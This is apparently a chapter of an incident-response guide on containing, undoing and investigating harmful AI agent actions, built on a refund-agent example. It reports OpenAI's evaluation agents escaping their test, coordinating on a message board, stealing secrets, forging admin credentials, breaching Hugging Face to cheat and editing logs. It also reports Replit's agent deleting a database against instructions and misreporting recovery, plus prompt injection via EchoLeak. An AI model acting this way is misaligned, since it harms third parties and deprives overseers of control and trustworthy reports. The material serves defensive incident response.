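At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool raised another alert, about unusual API calls from accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, agents had read 956 secrets from a store of keys and passwords, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. In a separate run that day, agents recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and made themselves a new administrator credential, which revoking the earlier credentials could not have prevented.

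In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six pods (groups of containers) that the agents had created. They removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that had carried messages. OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and initially cut off all outbound network access from the research environment.

Preserving evidence helped OpenAI on the same day. The agents had stored files in an account at another company, and OpenAI arranged to preserve those files as well as remove them. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were probably behind the break-in. If responders had only deleted the files, they might have taken longer to find this out.

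Stopping the model itself took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with its model family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model and others derived from it. But on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI may not have had a complete list of where these models were running, a problem the fifth containment step is meant to address.

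### Why the early signals did not stop the run

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. The Axios description fits 27 June, when the run continued even though responders had already correctly identified both the message board and the agents' route into the network.

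OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice. A likely reason is that a port sweep looks like normal behaviour for an agent during a hacking test. Tracing the activity to ExploitGym may have made it seem harmless, but it didn't show that the agents would stay inside the test. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an online proposal for managing such events, recommends preserving evidence before a preferred explanation becomes the official one. In this case, the explanation was incomplete but correct, which probably made it harder to question.

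When OpenAI repaired Artifactory on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. Responders had found the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. To the leaders, the incident must have looked like a compromised server, for which the repair was a sensible response.

The repair didn't address why the agents had gone outside the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. When the evaluation resumed, the agents faced tasks of the same kind and went looking for help again.

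A halt on 27 June might therefore not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had stopped the run, fixed the flaw and restarted two days later, the agents might have found another way out, as they did on 8 July. An earlier halt might have helped more. The research model that drove the attack had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and Willison dates the start of that training to 11 June. If the team that saw the messages in May had been able to get Artifactory closed to agents, the model would at least not have trained with access to the board.

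### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI says part of the problem was that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly under either safety or security, and that the expertise to recognise it was spread across several teams. The company is now adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its incident response plan. The protocol will list behaviours that staff must escalate, such as attempts to get around a boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. It will also specify which teams take part and who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. With such a protocol in place on 27 June, the decision would not have been left to whoever was on call.

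OpenAI used to monitor models' chains of thought mainly during internal coding, and has extended this monitoring to training and evaluation. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm.

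The last rule is probably the most important change. In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, whereas under the new rule it would stop unless somebody could show that the alert was mistaken. If the two half-hour limits had applied to the alert of 19 July, they would have led to a pause by about 13:00 UTC, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. However, OpenAI describes the limits for its chain-of-thought monitors, and the alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from a security tool. The response to that tool's alerts will depend largely on escalation rules that OpenAI is still writing.

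CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the work will pause automatically when problems go unresolved, but for now people have to pause it themselves. OpenAI is still building software to end an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and a tool to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate itself, after learning exactly what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach.

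A small retailer can adopt the same rule without any of this machinery. Whoever is on call may revoke the refund key without asking anyone, and only a manager may restore it. If the person on call doesn't answer, NIST's 2012 guide suggests trying again, waiting perhaps 15 minutes and then going to the next level of management. The retailer may want a shorter wait if its agent can refund a whole batch in one call.

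## Undoing what the call did

By the time the retailer has revoked the refund key and copied the evidence, some of the €9,560 has reached customers who never asked for it, and the rest is on its way. How much the retailer gets back depends on what kind of effect each refund has had so far and how fast somebody acts.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible effects

Database researchers worked on this problem long before agents existed. Gray (1981) separated actions that nobody needs to undo, such as changes to a temporary file, from actions that the system must be able to undo. He set apart a last group, "real" actions, which nobody can undo once they have happened. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, a benchmark of how agents recover from faults, sort the effects of an agent's tools in a similar way:

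- An effect is reversible if the operator can put the earlier state back, for instance by restoring a record that the system has only marked as deleted.
- It is compensable if the effect stands but a new action can offset it. A settled refund has happened, but the customer can pay again.
- It is irreversible if no later action removes it. Nobody can make a customer unread an email. A company can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless, but it has no such remedy for a leaked medical record.

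An effect can move from one group to another over time. A deleted Railway volume can now be restored for 48 hours, but may be permanently lost after that. Responders should therefore start with the effects with the nearest deadlines, even if others involve more money.

### Getting data back

With soft deletion, the system marks a record as deleted and hides it from ordinary searches but leaves the data in place. Removing the mark restores the record. A scheduled job usually erases marked records later, so a responder should pause that job first.

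A snapshot is a copy of a whole database or disk at one moment. Restoring it undoes every later change, including work that had nothing to do with the agent. Point-in-time restore is more precise because the system also keeps a log of every change made after the snapshot. To return to 14:59, just before an agent's call at 15:00, the system loads the snapshot, applies the logged changes in order and stops at 14:59.

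A recovery can be measured by its recovery point and its recovery time. The recovery point is the latest moment to which the operator can restore the data, and anything written after it is lost. The recovery time is how long it takes to get the service working again. If a shop takes a snapshot at 2:00 every night and its database is deleted at 15:00, it loses thirteen hours of orders, even if the restore takes only ten minutes. PocketOS's recovery point was at first three months old. Once Railway found the data, the recovery point was close to the moment of deletion, but the recovery time was about two days.

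A restore can also destroy good data. Suppose an agent deletes 500 customer records at 15:00 and the team notices at 17:00. Restoring the live database to 14:59 would bring back the records but erase two hours of new orders. The team should instead restore to a separate database, check whether any of the deleted customers have signed up again, and then copy only the missing records across.

All of this assumes complete backups. In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), the agent ran Prisma, a database tool, and named the live database as its "shadow" database, a scratch area that Prisma empties before rebuilding the tables. This wiped all 22 tables. The two tables for blog posts and API keys disappeared entirely because they were missing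 from the outdated files Prisma used to rebuild the structure. Backups restored only part of the content, and the developer had to reconstruct the rest from other sources.

In October 2026 the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a television season, *The Challenge Sverige*, because a backup failed. It is doubtful whether an AI agent was involved. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeats a claim by sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the edit. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. TV4 has not published the details, so outsiders can't check either version.

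TV4's programme director acknowledges that the backup system failed. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again, but several hundred days of work are gone and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027. A test restore before the incident would probably have exposed the problem, whoever or whatever deleted the files.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but he says it deleted his production database anyway.

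When Lemkin then asked about recovery, the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. He tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote on 18 July, in a post that LatestLY reproduces. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already listed database changes among the things a rollback would reverse.

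Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. He also promised Lemkin a refund and said that Replit had backups. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* covers Masad's reply but still says, as the agent had, that Lemkin could not roll back the changes. Lemkin's own post contradicts this.

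The wrong answer could have done more damage than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the database by hand, or overwritten recoverable data. When an agent reports that recovery is impossible, the operator should check the provider's documentation and ask its support staff. Nobody should write new data to the damaged system until the support staff have answered.

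### Sagas and compensating actions

A database backup doesn't help when one task has changed several companies' systems. The retailer can't restore its payment provider's data to yesterday's state, so it has to offset the effects one at a time.

The standard method comes from *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987). *Sagas* proposes splitting a long database transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, to keep it from holding up shorter transactions. The system guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that did complete.

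The Main Thread, a software newsletter, gives the example of an online order:

| Step | Compensating action |
|---|---|
| 1. Create the order | Cancel the order |
| 2. Reserve the goods | Release the goods |
| 3. Charge the customer | Refund the customer |
| 4. Schedule the shipment | Cancel the shipment |
| 5. Send a confirmation | None |

If step 4 fails, the software refunds the customer, releases the goods and cancels the order. It undoes the steps in reverse order because later steps depend on earlier ones. If it cancelled the order first and then crashed, the shop would still have the customer's money for an order that no longer existed.

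Sagas repair tasks that stop halfway, but the refund call finished without an error. It is closer to a case in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990), where a transaction is "committed erroneously". The system detected no error, and the reason to reverse the transaction emerged only later, when others may already have relied on it. The paper proposes undoing the faulty transaction in substance and leaving the later ones intact, even if the final state differs from the one that would have existed without the mistake.

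One of their examples is a customer who returns something to a shop. The sale may already have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. Whether to cancel that order and whether to give cash or store credit are matters of shop policy that can't be worked out from a database. The retailer faces similar choices, and a manager should make them before anyone writes a script.

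A compensating action can fail too. Suppose the retailer asks its payment provider to charge a customer €40 and the connection drops before the response arrives. The retailer doesn't know whether the charge went through, and retrying could charge the customer twice. The retailer can retry safely if it attaches an idempotency key, a unique string that the provider stores with the result. If the same key arrives again, the provider returns the stored result instead of charging again. The retailer should build the key from fixed facts, such as the incident and order numbers, so that a script restarted after a crash produces the same key.

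### The 239 refunds

Before it repairs anything, the retailer needs a list of what happened. The payment provider's records show all 240 refunds, but the agent can't supply this list, and its summary may well read "refunded €40". *List all refunds*, in the documentation of the payment processor Stripe, describes how to request such a list. Each entry includes the refund's amount, time, original payment and status, such as pending, succeeded or cancelled.

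1. Export every refund from shortly before the agent's call until the moment the key stopped working.
2. Use the request log to keep only the refunds made with the agent's key.
3. Match each refund to an order and remove those that somebody had properly requested. That leaves 239.
4. Look for effects that followed from the refunds. The shop's software may have emailed the customers, marked the orders as cancelled or told the warehouse to hold parcels.
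5. Compare the total with the money that left the retailer's balance. If the figures differ, the list is incomplete.

In this example, the list looks like this:

| Effect | Number | Amount | Kind | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pending refunds | 150 | €6,000 | Reversible | Cancel them |
| Settled refunds | 89 | €3,560 | Compensable | Ask the customers to pay again |
| Notification emails | 239 | – | Irreversible | Send corrections |

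The pending refunds come first, since each can settle at any moment. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that refunds come out of the business's available balance, and that card refunds are held as pending if the balance is too low. A balance of €3,600 would have covered 90 refunds, including the one the customer wanted. The other 150 would wait until the balance recovered, and the next morning's sales could then pay for them.

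The retailer also may not be able to cancel a refund that is still "pending". Stripe's *Canceling a refund* warns of a "very short window", and staff must cancel card refunds by hand in Stripe's dashboard. The API cancels only refunds that are waiting for the customer to do something, such as enter bank details. At 30 seconds each, 150 cancellations would take one person 75 minutes. The example assumes that all 150 succeed, but a real retailer might run out of time to cancel some of them.

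For the 89 settled refunds, Stripe advises creating a new charge and suggests sending the customer a payment link. The retailer should ask before it takes any money, because the refund was its own mistake and the customers haven't agreed to another payment. It will probably pay a processing fee on each new charge. Some customers will ignore the request, and the retailer may decide that €40 isn't worth a second reminder.

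The correction emails should go out only after the retailer knows what happened to each refund. A customer whose refund the retailer cancelled needs to hear that no money is coming and that the order stands. A customer who received the money needs an apology and the payment link. If all 239 got the same message, some would pay back a refund they never received.

### Checking the recovery

The retailer first exports the refunds again to confirm that the provider lists all 150 as cancelled, because a script that reports success may only have sent the requests.

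It then has to account for whatever changed while it was working. Suppose five of the 89 customers believed the refund email and sent their goods back. The retailer now owes them the money it paid by mistake, and charging them again would be a new error. The wanted refund also has to stay, as do any that staff issued properly that afternoon. Korth and colleagues suggest comparing the repaired records with those that would exist if everything except the faulty transaction had happened. Each remaining difference should have an explanation, such as a correction email or a new payment.

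If 60 of the other 84 customers pay and the retailer gives up on the remaining 24, the sum works out as follows:

| Outcome | Refunds | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | 150 | €6,000 |
| Owed after all, because the goods came back | 5 | €200 |
| Paid again by customers | 60 | €2,400 |
| Written off | 24 | €960 |
| Total | 239 | €9,560 |

Before the retailer closes the recovery, the total has to match the original list and every refund has to appear in exactly one row. Somebody also has to go through the follow-on effects from the fourth step of the list, because an order still on hold at the warehouse wouldn't appear in this table.

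### Research on undo for agents

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, brought undo to language-model agents. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the code beforehand, but that judging afterwards is acceptable only if they can reverse a bad result or limit its damage. Their software, GoEx, keeps a table that pairs actions with undo actions. If an action has no entry, a language model writes the undo call. Patil and colleagues concede that this guarantees nothing, but say the model can be wrong "at most once", because the table records whether the undo worked. For databases, GoEx can instead hold a transaction open until the user approves it, which is slower but reliable. For emails, it can only restrict which credentials the agent gets.

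Being wrong once is tolerable if the action is small. For the refund agent, once was enough to pay out €9,560.

Later systems try to delay effects or rewind the agent. *Cordon* (2026) presents software that intercepts tool calls, collects their effects in a transaction and checks them together before releasing any externally. This would have stopped the 240 refunds only if the check covered the requests the refund tool produced, because the agent's own call looked like one refund. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes restoring the agent's context and working environment to the same earlier point, while keeping a memory of the failed attempts so the agent can try something else.

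*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a serious weakness of rewinding with a simulated bank. After an agent transferred money, a crash returned it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The bank's software rejected duplicate reference numbers, but the restored agent wrote a new request with a new number. The transfer went through twice in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without a restore. In another test, a restored agent reused a single-use approval in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature. A server that kept a list of used approvals refused the reused approvals. The samples are small and involved one model, but the mechanism is simple enough that other agents probably share it.

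Rewinding a retailer's refund agent to the moment before the call would recover no money, and the agent might issue all 240 refunds again. Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible calls and having a second model compare new calls with the log, but they have not yet built this.

Sah and colleagues tested a related fault, in which the outside service carries out a request but the confirmation never reaches the agent. They used 12 simulated business workflows and ran each trial with and without the fault. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. With the fault, they recovered in only 46.7% of the trials they had completed without it. Agents that simply retried produced a duplicate effect in 53.3% of trials. Idempotency keys reduced this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services tracked them.

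The remedy worked much better after Sah and colleagues added duplicate checks to all twelve services. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, then recovered in 97.2% of the trials they could otherwise complete, up from 33.2%, with no duplicates. But when the fault occurred halfway through a change with several parts, retrying never worked, with or without keys. Checking the state of the system before retrying helped in 25.9% of cases.

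These tests provide little evidence about undoing an unwanted call, despite the benchmark's name. Sah and colleagues left out sagas because their agents had no compensating actions prepared, and they did not test faults during compensation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for undoing outside effects such as payments were even rarer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and concludes that they all depend on what the outside provider allows once an effect has left the operator's systems. Stripe's cancellation window may matter more to the retailer than any recovery software it installs.

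### Letting the agent carry out the repair

The agent that made the mistake could also fix it, as agents do under the AIR framework. It works quickly, can do repetitive jobs without fatigue and already has access to the right systems. If refunds are settling by the minute, waiting for a person loses money.

Nobody knows yet why the agent left out the order number, and it could do so again while charging customers. To undo the call, it would also need a working payment key, which the retailer has just revoked for good reason. Replit's agent was wrong about whether recovery was possible, and Sah and colleagues found that agents often repeat a payment when they don't receive a response to the first one.

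The retailer can get most of the speed with less risk by using an ordinary script for the repair wherever the provider's API permits. The script takes the approved list of refund IDs, tries one, waits for a person to check the result and then does the rest. It uses a key that can't issue refunds, and it stops if the number or total of refunds exceeds that on the list.

An agent is more useful for the parts that require reading. It could search customers' messages for people who have already returned their goods, or draft the correction emails, with staff checking its work before anything is sent. It could also restore soft-deleted records by itself, as long as a mistake would be just as easy to reverse. A manager should approve any new charge to a customer, because a wrong charge would be a second unauthorised payment.

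## Reconstructing how the agent reached the call

The retailer knows from the payment provider's export which refunds went out, but it doesn't yet know whether the agent ever had the order number, whether the tool lost it, or whether another program used the same key. To find out, an investigator has to rebuild the decision trace, usually from records that several companies hold.

### Three records of one call

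The model's inputs and outputs are the exact text the scaffold sent to the model and the exact text the model returned, including the tool call. They show what information the agent had when it made the call, but not whether the call had any effect.

The scaffold's log records which checks then ran on the tool call, what the tool's code added, what request the code sent and what reply it got. In the refund case, this log is the only record of the step that turned a call for one customer into a request for 240 orders.

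The API's audit log shows the request the payment provider received, the key sent with it and what the provider's system did. It doesn't include the customer's message or the model's reasoning, but neither the agent nor the retailer can edit it.

An investigator can learn a lot when these records disagree. If the model wrote a refund call but the payment provider has no matching request, something blocked the call or it failed on the way. If the provider recorded a refund but the model wrote no refund call, a member of staff, another program or a thief may have used the key. The agent may also have sent the request from a terminal, in which case the scaffold would log a command instead of a refund call.

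The records of prompts and tool calls may not be independent. Many scaffolds save both, so a bug that cuts off long entries could damage both. If the model developer still has its own copy of the prompts, the investigator should ask for it.

### What to keep

Ezell and colleagues divide the information that investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Applied to the refund agent, their items answer these questions:

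| Group | Information | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt | Did the agent have the €100 rule? |
| | User prompt | What exactly did the customer ask for? |
| | External information | Did a document or web page contain planted instructions? |
| | Logs of scaffold components | Which checks ran, and what did the tool add? |
| | Reasoning | Did the model mention the order number before leaving it out? |
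| | Responses and actions | What did the model ask the refund tool to do? |
| | Timestamps and identifiers | Which run and which component does an entry belong to? |
| System documentation and access | Documentation and change logs | Did anyone change the model, prompt or scaffold shortly before? |
| | Artifacts, such as the scaffold's code | What does the software do when the order number is missing? |
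| | Version, temperature and random seed | Which settings should a test use? |
| | Access to the model and system | Can an investigator give the same model the same input? |
| Tool information | Name and version | Which refund tool ran? |
| | Actions and services | Could it refund more than one order? |
| | Instructions for use | Did they explain what a missing order number does? |
| | Access requirements | Which key did the agent use, and how did it get it? |
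| | Stored and personal data | Did the tool use anything from an earlier session? |
| | State before and after | Which orders were in the batch? |
| | Errors and limits | Had an earlier attempt with the order number failed? |

(Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and the seed is the number that starts the random draw.)

Ezell and colleagues propose that an incident report include redacted activity logs, the exact version of the model and system, any settings that aren't sensitive, and a basic description of each tool. Developers and operators would keep the complete logs and sensitive material such as the scaffold's code, and give an investigator access on request.

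The paper recommends linking to an archived copy of a tool's public documentation, where it exists, from the time of the incident. Railway changed its API within days of the PocketOS deletion, so anyone who tests it now will see different behaviour.

Some of the information may not be in any log. If a browser agent's log consists of screenshots, the log may not show that someone accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session. Users also know things the companies may not, such as which accounts they gave the agent access to.

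The paper uses a flaw called EchoLeak to show how little outsiders can conclude without these records. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's output and reasoning, and the change logs for its defences to narrow this down.

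### Joining the records

An investigator can link log entries from different systems if they share an identifier. The chat log has an ID for the conversation, and each tool call and each request to the payment provider has its own. The scaffold handles both the tool call and the request, so its log should record their IDs together. Otherwise, the investigator has to match refunds to tool calls by amount and time, which may work in a shop with one refund an hour but probably not if the agent issues several a minute.

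A credential can also identify an agent if each agent has its own. OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same credential for Artifactory, the package service that its agents used as a message board. A log entry showing only that credential could have come from any of those workloads.

Distributed tracing passes identifiers between programs automatically. The program that receives the customer's message creates a trace ID and includes it in every request it makes to another program. Each piece of work, called a span, records the trace ID, its own ID, the ID of the span that started it (its parent), and its start and end times. Software can then draw the run as a tree. A parent must have started before its child, even if their recorded times suggest otherwise. The tree often covers only the retailer's own systems, because an outside payment provider may not store the retailer's trace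 ID.

To save money, operators often keep only a sample of their traces. A retailer that randomly keeps 1% of them has a 99% chance of losing the one it needs after a bad refund. It should keep every trace in which a tool moves money.

The main attempt at a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data on how software runs. Its conventions for generative AI are usable but unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported that they were still in "Development" status in May 2026 and had changed in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. Since version 1.41, the label on a tool-call span must include the tool's name, which should make refund calls easier to find.

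An operator that follows the conventions may still lack the evidence it needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require a conversation ID only when one is available, and recommend recording an ID for each model response. Recording the system instructions and messages is opt-in, so a retailer that never opted in might know after an incident that the model read 100 tokens and wrote 180, but not have the text. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, developers whose own code manages the conversation history may add the conversation ID themselves, so a retailer that wrote its own scaffold should check that the ID is being added.

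Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", but OpenTelemetry said existing software should not switch to the new conventions by default. Two components of one agent may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for one name would miss records that use the other.

### The refund, entry by entry

Suppose the retailer has collected six entries for the refund. C7 is the conversation, T1 is the tool call, and Q9 is the request to the payment provider. The table lists the entries in their true order, with the time each system recorded.

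| Step | Recorded time | Source | Entry | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:08.0 | Retailer's chat log | Customer asks for €40 back and gives the order number | C7 |
| 2 | 14:02:12.4 | Model developer's record | Model writes a refund call without an order number | C7, T1 |
| 3 | 14:02:13.2 | Scaffold's log | Tool fills in the current batch and sends the request | T1, Q9 |
| 4 | 14:02:10.9 | Payment provider's log | Provider accepts the request and creates 240 refunds, €9,600 in all | Q9 |
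| 5 | 14:02:14.6 | Scaffold's log | Tool receives a reply reporting success | T1, Q9 |
| 6 | 14:02:16.0 | Model developer's record | Model reads the result and writes to the customer | C7, T1 |

The timestamps put the refunds a second and a half before the model's tool call, but at least one clock is wrong. The provider's entry contains Q9, an ID that the tool created when it sent the request in step 3, so the provider must have received the request after that. An investigator who sorted the entries by time alone would conclude that the agent couldn't have caused the refunds, and might spend days looking for a stolen key.

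The entries also show roughly how large the error is. The tool sent the request at 14:02:13.2 and had the reply by 14:02:14.6, so the provider must have accepted it between those times. The provider's clock was therefore 2.3 to 3.7 seconds behind the scaffold's, and the actual difference in this example was three seconds.

The provider's clock was wrong, unless the scaffold's and the developer's clocks both were. If the scaffold's clock had been fast instead, the tool would have sent the request no later than 14:02:10.9, which is before the model wrote the tool call (14:02:12.4 by the developer's clock).

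With the steps in the correct sequence, the table shows two changes. The order number disappears between steps 1 and 2, and one order becomes 240 between steps 2 and 3. The tool's code explains the second change. To explain the missing order number, the investigator needs the full text that the model received before step 2, because the number may never have reached the model.

### When part of the record is missing

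Model developers don't keep that text forever. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero retention, under which the developer stores nothing by default. These terms change, so an operator should check its contract. If the retailer's accountant finds the refunds in a monthly review, the developer's copy may already be gone. The scaffold's log could still show that the tool received a call without an order number, but nobody could tell whether the prompt had contained one.

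Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation begins. Even if nothing has gone wrong yet, they would keep logs longer for agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions, a group that includes refund agents.

A complete chat log can mislead, because the model may have received something shorter. When a long run no longer fits in the context window, many scaffolds replace the older messages with a summary. Suppose a customer gives an order number at the start, then discusses a broken kettle for forty messages, and the summary leaves the number out. An investigator who has only the chat log couldn't tell whether the agent ignored the number or the scaffold removed it. The operator should therefore save each prompt as the scaffold sent it.

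The recorded reasoning is also often incomplete because some developers show customers only a summary of the model's chain of thought, or hide it altogether. If the summary doesn't mention the order number, the model may still have written about it in the full text. Version 1.41 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, which can at least show that some reasoning took place. Even the full text may not be a faithful account of what led to the call.

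The model may also have changed since the incident. An operator usually requests a model by a general name, and the developer decides which version to run. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model requested, such as "gpt-4", and the model that generated the response, such as "gpt-4-0613". An update can change a model's behaviour substantially. In April 2025, one made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and even OpenAI was unsure which of its changes had caused this. If the retailer recorded only the general name, a test next month may run on a different version, and a clean result would be weak evidence about the version that left out the order number. The same applies to the system prompt, the scaffold and the tool.

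Customers' names, addresses and complaints are personal data, and the retailer may have to remove them before it shares the logs. An older edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* required software that captures prompts to let operators turn off the capture, partly for privacy. But redaction can remove evidence of what caused the incident. If a customer's address field contained an instruction to refund everyone, replacing every address with "[removed]" would delete it. If the retailer instead replaces each distinct value with a unique code, an outside investigator can at least see whether the order number in the customer's message also appears in the prompt. Someone with permission to read the original logs should still check them for planted text.

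The agent may have been able to edit the log. Redwood Research, a non-profit that examined transcripts from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, found that agents had modified some action logs within their reach, though the transcripts did not come from those logs. If the agent could write to a log, each entry needs support from another record, and a missing entry doesn't prove that nothing happened. The operator can avoid most of this doubt by sending each entry straight to a system the agent has no credentials for.

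### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face had to start with its own logs when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems that month. It didn't have the agents' prompts, outputs or reasoning, and at first it didn't know whose agents they were.

Hugging Face published its technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The account's summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, covers about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face could recover, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. Daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) show that 44% of them took place on 11 July.

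Most of the individual commands came from the agents' own logs. The agents had used a machine outside both companies as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the break-in. Its investigators identified the commands in those logs and matched them with entries from Hugging Face's own API and the machines that process datasets. The figure of 17,600 is a minimum because it excludes actions that left no surviving entry.

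The log held too many actions for anyone to read by hand in a reasonable time. Hugging Face's first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), says the company ran analysis agents based on a language model over the whole log. The agents helped build the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real effects from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

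Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but these refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Forlini (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before an incident. A retailer's refund logs are unlikely to trigger a refusal, but they contain customer data, which is a good reason to analyse them in-house.

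The model also helped decode what the agents had disguised. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the secrets that the agents had taken, and Hugging Face found four times as many after working out the encoding. Such results are fairly easy to trust because a decoded password can be checked against the real one, but a model's opinion about what an intruder was trying to do is harder to check.

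Hugging Face's logs showed that the agents had read an internal database but not written to it, and network traffic records ruled out a bulk copy. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test they were taking. Hugging Face could close the entry points, replace credentials and assess the damage without knowing why the agents had accessed its systems.

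Several of the company's security tools raised alerts during the break-in, but nobody combined them in time. The company later combined these records as evidence, and doing so earlier might have limited the damage.

Hugging Face was much less certain about why the agent had attacked. On 16 July it didn't know which model had driven the attack. Eleven days later, after OpenAI came forward and contributed to the report, Hugging Face described the motive as an attempt to cheat on a test, but only "as far as we were able to infer". Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the report, thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because it had made every destructive call to the cloud provider in a mode that only simulates the action. The simulated calls are useful evidence, but an intruder might also make them to check what a credential allowed before a real deletion.

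Hugging Face's records also made the intruder look like a single agent, and the summary calls it "the agent". OpenAI's August report shows that agents from several separate evaluation runs took part and shared Hugging Face credentials on their message board. Hugging Face could see that a credential had been used, but not that one agent had found it and another had picked it up from a note. Credentials also linked the two companies' investigations on 20 July, in effect serving as the shared identifier.

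A third set of records came from a security company that had been monitoring public repositories. *Dead drops in public* (2026), the company's sponsored article in SC Media, describes 510 files the company recovered from two repositories where the agents had stored their working material. The agents uploaded the files over an eight-and-a-half-hour stretch of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. For that stretch, the files provide a partial check on the other accounts, which relied on whatever the logging systems had kept.

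Hugging Face also asked OpenAI for the agents' traces. When eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported the request, OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not publicly agreed to release the traces. OpenAI worked with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and with Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour. Readers can therefore compare OpenAI's report with an account by people who have seen transcripts, though they can't check the transcripts themselves.

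## How far the agent's own account can be trusted

Hugging Face recovered thousands of the agents' commands but could only infer why the agents had sent them. An operator that still has its agent can ask it why it acted. The retailer could type "Why did you refund 240 orders?" It could also read the chain of thought that the model wrote before the call. Both are the agent's own account, but the model produces them in different ways, and they deserve different amounts of trust.

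### Reasoning before the call, explanations after it

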